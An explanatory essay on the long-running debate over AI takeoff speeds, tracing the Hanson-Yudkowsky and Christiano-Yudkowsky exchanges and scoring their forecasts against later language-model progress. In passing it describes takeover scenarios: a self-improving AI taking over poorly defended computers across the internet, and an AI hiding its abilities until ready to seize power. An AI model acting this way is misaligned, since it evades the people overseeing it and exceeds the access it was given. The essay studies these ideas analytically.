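# Language models and the fast-takeoff view: sooner than predicted, and smoother

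## What "faster" and "smoother" mean for AI progress

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition they call the takeoff. Proponents of the fast-takeoff view expect it to last hours to months and to begin before AI has transformed the world. Gradualists expect weaker AI to transform the world years before overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives.

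Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view. He and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky in 2008, though he expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and now heads the Alignment Research Center.

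People who expected a sudden jump in AI now expect powerful AI sooner than they used to, though no sudden jump prompted the change. Between their old forecasts and their new ones came several years of language models, most of them somewhat better than the ones before. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. In August, the most bullish of them had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, has reached similar dates. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, will be powerful enough to overthrow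 the government within a year.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training procedure then shifts each parameter slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can continue sentences, proofs and computer programs. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

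Scaling means improving a language model by using more computation, data and parameters with broadly the same method. As computation grows, the error in predicting text falls along a regular curve, so a developer can estimate a model's error before building it. But the curve doesn't show at what point a model will first be able to run a laboratory or write a working cyberattack. In *Language models surprised us*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded in 2023 that progress in that year and the year before had surprised most experts. Experts could be surprised even though the curve was regular, because they could be wrong about how steep it was or about what a model at a given point on it would be able to do.

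### Four questions in one word

Calling AI progress "fast" can be a claim about when a level of ability arrives, how smooth the path to it is, how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability, or how much the economy changes before superintelligence. A claim about one of these does not settle the others.

A timeline is a forecast of the date by which AI reaches a stated level of ability, and it tells readers little if that level is vague. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be counting down to, including a system with particular skills, an effect on the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. Even one person's dates for different events can be many years apart. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20%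 chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while his median date for full automation is 2040.

Progress is smooth if each step stays close to the earlier trend, however steep that trend is. A discontinuity is a step far above the trend, and its size is how long the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. Smoothness can be measured in more than one way on real data, and the choice of method matters. Smooth progress may still be hard to predict, for example if developers double their spending one year and freeze it the next.

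The human range is the span of ability between a weak human performer and the best one, and AI may take anywhere from days to decades to cross it. Takeoff also includes progress beyond the best human. For example, an AI could take ten years to improve from the level of a poor mathematician to that of the best, then far surpass the best within a month.

Steady growth in AI output need not look steady in figures for the whole economy. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into what AI produces and what people produce. Suppose that total output is the sum of the two, that human output stays constant, and that AI output triples every year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it is a little over 1% of human output. From then on, the whole economy grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third, 50% in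 the fourth, and 100% in the fifth. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but an economist watching total output would see nothing strange in the first year and an upheaval by the fifth.

How closely the real economy resembles this sum depends on whether people and AI are more productive together than apart. If they are, AI's contribution appears earlier and the upheaval is more spread out. One commenter on the post thought this effect was strong enough to slow the takeoff considerably, and another thought it was small enough to ignore.

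Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most sharply here. Christiano holds that weaker AI will already have radically transformed the world before powerful AI arrives, and *Arguments about fast takeoff* proposes a test of this claim based on world output. In their published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky predicts that world output will stay on its usual track until the world ends abruptly. He argues that regulation and reluctance keep new technology from spreading through the economy until an AI is capable enough to get around them. Impressive AI alongside ordinary economic growth is therefore consistent with the fast-takeoff view.

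### Two invented curves

A hypothetical index of AI ability rises from 1 in 2020 to 1,024 in 2030. One curve doubles every year, while another grows by 20% a year until 2029 and makes up the difference in the final year.

| Year | Steady doubling | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 2028 | 256 | 4.3 |
| 2029 | 512 | 5.2 |
| 2030 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Both curves arrive on the same date, so forecasters would report the same timeline whichever curve they believed in. But the curves differ greatly in smoothness. The steady curve stays on its trend throughout, while the late-jump curve's final step makes as much progress in one year as 29 years of 20% growth.

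If the weak human performer is at 64 and the best is at 1,024, the steady curve enters the human range in 2026 and takes four years to cross it. The late-jump curve is still far below the range in 2029 but has crossed it by 2030.

People living through each curve would also revise their forecasts differently. An observer of the late-jump curve who extends the trend in 2029 will expect the index to reach 1,024 in 2058, and will learn within the year that this is wrong. Steady doubling brings no such shock, but a forecast can still change. Suppose an observer of steady doubling starts out believing that ability doubles every two years, which puts 1,024 in 2040. A few more data points correct the slope, and the forecast moves ten years earlier, to 2030, without any jump in ability. A timeline can therefore shorten while progress stays smooth, which makes the situation described above much less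 strange. It is still unclear whether the people who shortened their timelines this way had a theory that predicted a smooth path or one that predicted a jump.

### The trouble with "slow takeoff"

Gradualists have often called their own view "slow takeoff". The name was an unlucky choice because the "slow" curve in the table is the steady one, and it is higher than the other in every year between the two ends. Christiano (2018) made the same point in *Takeoff speeds*, where he said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner.

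In the 2024 LessWrong post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, the pseudonymous writer Raemon complained of having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, as most newcomers would. But the smooth takeoff it refers to may well take less. If AI helps to build better AI throughout, the gains compound from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. Raemon worried that policy makers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time.

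Scott Alexander, who had also used the term, came to regret it. The researcher Tom Davidson had forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within a year after that, without any sudden jumps. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that no point on it is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but which you still would not want to ski down. In the invented curves, an index that multiplies by sixteen every year is as smooth as one that doubles every year, but it crosses the whole human range in one year instead of four.

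Yudkowsky objects to the claim that slow means sooner, and the objection has some force. The table has both curves arrive in 2030 so that they can be compared, but the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on how intelligence scales, which is part of what the two sides dispute. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky says the correct drawing has the "slow" line starting to rise a little before the "fast" one peaks, and reaching the top later. He adds that people with slow-takeoff views usually expect AI's large effects to come later. So "smooth is sooner" is true of two curves with the same end date, but it was often false as a description of what gradualists forecast.

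Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", but commenters disagreed even about what the words should describe. One cared most about the time between the first transformative AI and AI that is superhuman across the board, and pointed out that "smooth" does not describe it. If superintelligence needs only about three times the computation of the first transformative system, developers could scale from one to the other within a year. Progress could still follow a smooth curve, and the whole transition might still be decades away. Another commenter objected to any pair of opposites, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another.

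In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen proposes replacing talk of takeoff speeds with dates for milestones, such as the automation of coding or of all AI research, and the gaps between them. Larsen suspects that "slow takeoff" also carries unrelated hopes, such as that the public will wake up in time. A commenter agrees that the names are bad but defends the distinction between smooth and sharp takeoff as one of the main sources of disagreement about AI safety for about ten years. The commenter argues that exchanging dates shows what people expect but not why. Both points seem right, because a gap between dated milestones is much easier to check afterwards than an adjective, but a theory that predicts a jump still differs from one that predicts a slope when both give the same date.

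### Agreement on the date, disagreement on what follows

Ten years ago, arguments about the danger from AI were often about whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Cotra (2026) observes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that even people who doubt the danger now often expect such AI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, very soon, but expect AI that transforms the physical world only in the distant future. The time between the two is a measure of takeoff speed, which Cotra thinks has been central to the dispute all along.

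The classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to define and prefers to measure technological progress in the outside world. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the last twenty years. Supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, Cotra asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year will bring.

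On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology barely advances during that time, but then centuries' worth of it arrives in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. That takes longer and visibly changes the physical world before the fully automated scientist exists, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra's sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated science will make research modestly faster or only keep it from stagnating.

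Everyone in this thought experiment has the same 2028 timeline, but they would give a government very different advice. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can probably impose its will on all the others, but it cannot if the lead in weapons is only eight months. The case for slowing down AI also depends on how much new technology a year of delay would give people time to absorb.

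Cotra warns that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a less capable system by it than others do. Because they measure takeoff from that weaker system, they appear to expect a longer takeoff than they really do.

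## 2008 to 2018: what fast-takeoff views predicted before language models

The fast-takeoff view took its best-known form in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AI would probably go through a fast, local increase in ability at some point. Fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Local meant that it would happen inside one project while the rest of the world changed little by comparison. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else, and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Unlike most critics, Hanson objected to the locality rather than the speed. He agreed that an economy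 run by AI could grow much faster than ours, but doubted that one small system could outgrow everybody else put together.

Scott Alexander illustrated a hard (fast) takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow in January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February. His example shows how quickly AI might improve, but not in what year. The same is true of nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote in the debate.

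### The village idiot and Einstein

In his lectures, Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The first was the everyday one, from the village idiot to Einstein. The second had a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and continued to the right. He argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by a few genetic tweaks at most. He concluded that they are close together among all possible brain designs, with the chimpanzee much further away.

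The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, noting that he had been reading about planet-sized minds since he was twelve. He admitted that this was generalising from fiction.

The chart shows distances between designs. Predicting time from it also requires assuming that AI developers do not slow down along the line when they reach the human range. If they need ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, and the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is a fiftieth as wide, they would cross that gap in about ten weeks. The chart does not show when those ten weeks would come, which could be in 2015 or in 2215. The assumption could also be false, because matching the abilities of one brain may take much more work than matching those of a similar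 brain. Yudkowsky made a concession about the chart many years later.

### How the explosion was supposed to work

The theory behind the chart starts from the claim that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. Yudkowsky makes this claim in *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions from the end of the debate. His example of a deep insight is the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached.

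The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large, yet people build things no chimpanzee could. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding one last component makes a system far more powerful. He also allowed that the human lineage had enough time for many separate adaptations, so there may have been no such component. If there is one, ability jumps when somebody finds it, but nobody knows how many components are still missing, which makes the date harder to forecast.

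Yudkowsky also thought a mind would need only modest computing power. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 took two billion steps in that time. He suspected that the brain runs so many processes in parallel mainly to make up for being slow, and that a correctly designed program on a midsize cluster could think much faster than a person. In his view, hardware was already ahead of theory, so once the theory caught up, machines would suddenly be able to think at computer speed. This argument gives no reason to expect a shortage of computers to delay AI, but it doesn't imply that AI will come soon if an idea is still missing.

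The third step is that one project pulls ahead. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, every later improvement also runs on all the new machines. Yudkowsky argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and so doubted that the many people outside the project could keep up by pooling their efforts.

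The fast-takeoff argument depends mostly on its last step, recursive self-improvement. A programmer might ask an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is usually an ordinary programming task, but if the AI uses the same algorithm for its own memory, solving the task also makes it better at the next one.

Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so total returns follow y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on those bonds too, so the total follows dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and grows as e^(mt).

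Exponential growth is smooth, though, and at 3% a year it is also slow. Compounding alone does not produce a jump, so Yudkowsky needed a stronger claim. He argued that a system working on itself would either stall or explode. A compiler that optimises its own code stalls after one gain in speed. EURISKO, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes before it stalled. For a system to improve at a pace between these extremes, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called passing through the "soft takeoff keyhole".

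He thought the keyhole was narrow because human timescales are arbitrary when measured in processor steps. A two-gigahertz processor takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and any transition people would call gradual has to fall within that range.

Commenters immediately attacked this. One pointed out that m can take any value, so the equation has no special keyhole and no line between fast and slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the trajectory in numbers and still rule out six months. He answered that predicting where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating how small a window it must pass through to hit the Earth. That is fair, but estimating the window is only useful with some idea of how likely the different growth rates are. For that he relied on evolution, which had improved brains up to the human level without visibly diminishing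 returns, and he thought an engineer with insight should do no worse. A critic replied that work within a single field usually does get harder, and that chipmakers had needed exponentially growing investment to keep up their pace.

Two details make the prediction less extreme than "weeks or hours" suggests. Yudkowsky expected the explosion only once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. Until then, human programmers would drive its progress, and one reader noted that this might give the world years or decades of warning. In *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky also wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson thought that in that case, if the AI were visible, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

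### A jump without a date

In 2008, a commenter accused Yudkowsky of the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a plan will take. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't be committing it, because he was giving neither a plan nor a timeframe.

He held to this for a long time. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", whose title means that no agreed signal will tell people when to start worrying. He wrote that they can act anyway or wait until it is too late to help much. This is a reason to prepare whether timelines are short or long. He later explained that dates are so hard to predict because people can see that a problem will be solved eventually, but almost never know when until it is two years away, and often not even then. For example, some people foresaw nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive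 in 1945.

So the early arrival of capable AI neither confirms nor refutes the 2008 theory. Its advocates may well have had private hunches about the year, but the steps above give no reason to prefer 2025 to 2075.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the subject at greater length. He treated self-improvement as an investment problem, where the return is the additional intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to become smarter. He proposed that each side of the dispute write down a curve of these returns, so that everybody could see which assumptions history had already refuted. The possible evidence included human evolution, the record of chess programs, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

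This version is more cautious than the blog posts. According to the outline in *New report*, the difficulty of improving minds almost certainly follows different curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers, so the evolutionary evidence is hard to use directly. The outline describes the minimum conditions for starting a foom as the main uncertainty.

The report also contains a partly hypothetical argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and all the years of thinking between Socrates and Turing in less than a day. Yudkowsky asked whether such minds would still need eighteen months to design the next generation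 of chips.

If researchers thought a million times faster, a doubling time of eighteen months would shrink to 47 seconds. The real figure would be longer, as Alexander also says, because factories and experiments would not speed up with the thinking. Still, the argument shows that the doubling time depends on who is doing the research, so a trend set by human researchers might not continue once AI replaces them. Years of smooth progress under human researchers are therefore weak evidence against an explosion after AI takes over the research, but much better evidence against a sudden jump before then, such as the one the last gear would bring.

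### Hanson's many small improvements

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of further tools. By 1968 his team could show the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. They had the right ideas well before almost anyone else, and they were using their own tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a trip forward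 in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that, besides a few key insights, a tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the others. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrink when competitors can copy each other. Farming and industry spread much more evenly than the first forms of life, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its next input. He thought this speed largely explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

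They agreed that the outcome depends on how many advances AI needs, but disagreed about the number. If a few insights are enough, the first team to have them all may win everything, whereas thousands of small improvements would be spread across many teams, and no team would get far ahead.

Hanson, the original gradualist, expected human-level AI to be very distant. As late as 2017 he wrote that it might take centuries at past rates of progress. Even if language models are taken as a victory for gradual progress, he was further off about timing than Yudkowsky, who had named no year.

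### What AlphaGo added

The debate next turned to the board game Go in October 2017, when Yudkowsky published *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, about the latest Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days of training and became the strongest version yet.

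Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the old debate. He understood Hanson to hold that accumulated human knowledge was the barrier to rapid gains. DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and built a better player, using a simple design and no market of specialised suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. People had made all these improvements, so progress could look like a small foom even without recursive self-improvement.

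He also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. That is reasonable as far as speed goes, but he also treated his error about how soon the ability would arrive as evidence for his account of how AI would develop. A gradualist who underestimated the rate of progress would have lost the same bet.

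Hanson replied that computer science had been producing simple, general tools for decades, and that some, such as sorting algorithms, were already superhuman. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool and expected others, but he argued that work in the real economy takes complicated combinations of many tools. In his view, his opponents had to believe that some last tool would make this complexity unnecessary.

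Readers also disagreed about how much a result in one game could prove. Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, which suits a program that learns by playing itself, but most of the economy is not like that. One commenter who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would change their view. AlphaGo Zero was a single data point in such a record. Another commenter counted it as the third or fourth, since similar networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari game playing.

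### Christiano's test

In 2018 Christiano made the gradualist view testable. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. The prediction quantifies his view that weaker AI will transform the world before more powerful AI arrives. According to Alexander, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

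The test contains no date either, and it doesn't measure smoothness. In the earlier example, human output is constant and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI and people produce equal amounts. In the four years before that, total output grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of the doubling the test requires, so perfectly regular growth counts as a fast takeoff. If AI output grew by a factor of 2.9 a year instead of 3, the economy would pass.

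World output may also be the wrong thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* lists Christiano's proxy among the uses of output figures that need at least a cautionary note. One reason for caution is Yudkowsky's argument about regulation. He also argues that an AI planning to seize power would hide its abilities until it was ready, so growth would look disappointing until then.

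For the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled quickly without a slower doubling first. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify, because output doubled then but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The case technically does not count, though, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200.

Christiano also had to answer the argument that evolution went from chimpanzees to humans quickly. Alexander compared the seven million years between them with the 500 million since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. He argued that AI companies are always looking for useful abilities and will find such gains as they appear. This convinced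 Alexander to stop putting much weight on the analogy. I think that is right for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but Christiano's reply is less reassuring about abilities nobody is testing for.

On recursive self-improvement, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing the process to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases on average 0.999 others, a reaction that starts with one neutron produces about a thousand in total and dies out. At 1.001, it grows without limit. Since a tiny change in the input can make an enormous difference to the output, he argued, the mediocre AI might come only five days before the great one.

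Alexander could not see what in AI corresponds to a neutron being lost. An AI keeps the improvements it finds, so it is in some sense above the threshold from the beginning, and the speed of takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes. Programmers were also already using AI to write code a little faster. To still predict a sudden jump, Yudkowsky had to assume that after AI began to help a little, better AI would help no more for a long time, and then superintelligence would arrive. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a plateau.

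### The debate reread in 2023

In 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a reviewer reread the 2008 debate to judge whose predictions had turned out better. The reviewer thought Hanson had done better on the source of progress, which he expected to be many small insights rather than a handful of big ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 in a hundred little things, which matched the reviewer's own impression of the field.

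One critic thought this confused the first version of a system with what the system requires. The first system to reach a new level often has many clumsy fixes that developers later remove. The key idea of the transformer, the network design behind these models, is very simple. As far as the critic could tell, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more computation, along with the engineering needed to run it at that size. The critic was willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and at most two concrete insights beyond GPT-3.

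The rereader conceded some of this and split the question up. Hanson looks right that many people in many places contribute the improvements. Yudkowsky is probably right that the finished design will be elegant, though "elegant" is hard to define. The rereader also suspected that people often cannot tell a deep insight from a clever trick at the time.

If the models are simple and owe most of their gains to far more computation, as the critic's defence holds, that supports Yudkowsky on architecture but counts against his expectation that a midsize cluster would be enough. Computing capacity on that scale is expensive and takes time to build, so developers have to add it in stages, and each stage produces a model they can release and a data point outsiders can plot.

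## 2020 to 2022: the forecasts made after GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 the year before, and much the same design. In late 2021, MIRI hosted a series of text conversations between the two sides of the takeoff debate and published the logs. The participants knew that scaling had worked so far, but not whether it would keep working.

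### What GPT-3 counted for

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how far GPT-3's abilities supported Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, which he thought was close to Christiano's. Amodei had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and seemed to have predicted something like it. In a later conversation between Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman, Cotra asked why GPT-3 did not count in favour of Christiano's view. Yudkowsky replied that it was "noticeable evidence" for both Amodei's view and Christiano's, because both views had led to narrower predictions of its success than his own had.

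It did not convince him that developers could reach human level by enlarging the same network to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. That figure came from comparisons with the brain. He said he had specific ideas for reaching general AI that weren't "just scaling up Stack More Layers". He would not describe them, reasoning that publishing them would help people build something dangerous if they were correct and would prove nothing if they were wrong.

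Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable disagreement on 21 September 2021. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 did not really understand what was going on, and that AI would overcome this before the world ended or changed beyond recognition. Yudkowsky expected this to take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano expected more layers to be enough, perhaps with a change to the loss (the number that training is designed to reduce).

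Christiano then named some possible innovations, and Yudkowsky rated how big a change each would be. He said that letting a model look back over three times as much text would be minor, but a hundred times as much would be "more of a game-changer". He was tempted to give a low rating to splitting a network into specialised parts and running only a few at a time. Christiano pointed out that, on these ratings, big changes were already happening more than once a year. He suggested asking instead whether a change keeps models on the old scaling curve or puts them far above it.

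Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano specified how to settle this, and later developments partly support both. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 fragments of text at once, and in 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million, well past Yudkowsky's hundredfold increase. Developers also began to train models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding good answers rather than accurate guesses at the next fragment, which looks much like Christiano's change to the loss. On balance the outcome favours Christiano, since most published designs are still variations on GPT-3's, though Yudkowsky could reply that the new training method was the missing innovation.

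Ngo also argued that if learning patterns from text can produce some abilities without general intelligence, it would be odd for those abilities to stop at a level exactly between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that they stop below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Yudkowsky allowed that a later GPT might hold its own against an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments it had read, but he thought it would still be unable to do science.

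In the same conversation, he conceded that he now thought the interval from village idiot to Einstein was "a little broader" than his old chart showed, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone in the world.

Language models have since far surpassed the village idiot in mathematics and programming. Either learning from patterns can achieve more than Yudkowsky suspected, or these models have some of the general intelligence that he thought GPT-3 lacked. His forecast doesn't include a way to tell which is true, so it is hard to score as wrong.

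### A guess that scaling had stalled

Yudkowsky told Shulman that he would not be terribly surprised if GPT-4 stayed on the benchmark graphs and yet "somehow does not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation". He thought it more likely that the graphs would stop being meaningful somewhere on the way to GPT-6. Shulman answered that people's impressions of how much sense a model made had tracked the benchmarks so far, and he expected this to continue. The scaling curves had held while the inputs grew by eight or nine factors of ten, and Shulman was fairly confident that they would hold for the next two, but not for ten more.

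A commenter under the transcript of the September conversation, almost certainly Yudkowsky, went further, claiming that stacking more layers had basically stopped improving real output at about GPT-3's level. The commenter thought this was why GPT-4, as OpenAI had indicated, would not be much bigger than GPT-3, although OpenAI could easily afford ten times as many parameters. Another reader objected that OpenAI planned to use far more computation for GPT-4, so it might have found a better use for the extra computation than making the model bigger.

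The guess was wrong. GPT-4 arrived in March 2023 and was obviously better than GPT-3 in conversation as well as on benchmarks. In the milder remark to Shulman, Yudkowsky only said what would not surprise him, so it counts little against him. But the comment was a real guess about the near future, and it was too pessimistic about the method that then brought capable AI sooner than predicted.

Yudkowsky had also explained how he would score forecasts. He said that predicting that a strong trend will continue often lets a forecaster "pick up a few pennies in front of the steamroller". If the trend then stops, that one failure outweighs all the earlier successes. As an invented example, suppose that Christiano's view gives a 95% chance that the next model stays on trend, and Yudkowsky's gives 70%. Each model that stays on trend multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by about 1.36, while one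 that falls off it multiplies them in Yudkowsky's favour by six, which cancels nearly six successes. One model that stayed on trend therefore could not settle the matter, but a long run of them would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

### Christiano on money, code and Nvidia

In a debate with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, Christiano also predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before general AI arrived. OpenAI had just released Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, and Christiano thought it was still useless in practice. He guessed that its revenue would climb quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers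 everywhere adopted it.

Starting from $10 million in 2022, Christiano's curve reaches $80 million in 2025. AI coding tools were earning more than $1 billion a year by the end of 2025. He was right that they would improve step by step and make money well before any takeoff, but his curve was too low by a factor of more than ten.

He also estimated that spending was about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected it to reach trillions by the time AI was automating its own development, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Later that month he added that low growth in AI overall would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it. Revenue is not in the trillions yet, but growth has been high. In 2023, people began to argue about what this growth implied for the two theories.

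Christiano's clearest miss was about Nvidia, which designs the graphics chips that most developers use to train AI. He thought Nvidia was selling them at about ten times what they cost to make, and that the market had so far been too small to attract rivals. He expected competition to reduce that markup and Nvidia's shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet the year before and lost, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%, but he said the loss only made him like the bet more.

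Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had not forecast this, but he had asked how such a lead could exist if competition works as Christiano says. It was a good question, because Christiano's case for gradual takeoff relies on investors crowding into anything valuable, so that nobody gets far ahead. Nvidia stayed ahead for years even though a great deal of money was at stake. But it is only one company, and a lead in selling chips is very different from a lead in AI that could overpower everybody else.

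The participants made several other forecasts in these conversations, none with a numerical probability for the event itself.

| Date | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | Christiano: world output will "very likely" grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe | Has not happened |
| 21 September 2021 | Yudkowsky: the time AI takes to go from barely doing a narrow task to beating every human at it will keep shrinking | Fits contest mathematics, which took a few years. Christiano also expected years rather than decades |
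| 21 September 2021 | Yudkowsky: spending above $50 billion on one general-AI project would weakly favour Christiano's view, and $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1 | OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre plan in January 2025. Nobody is near $10 trillion |
| 21 September 2021 | Christiano: robot cars and trucks will be everywhere, and factories may need half as many workers, before AI makes the economy explode | Robot taxis run in some cities. The rest has not happened |
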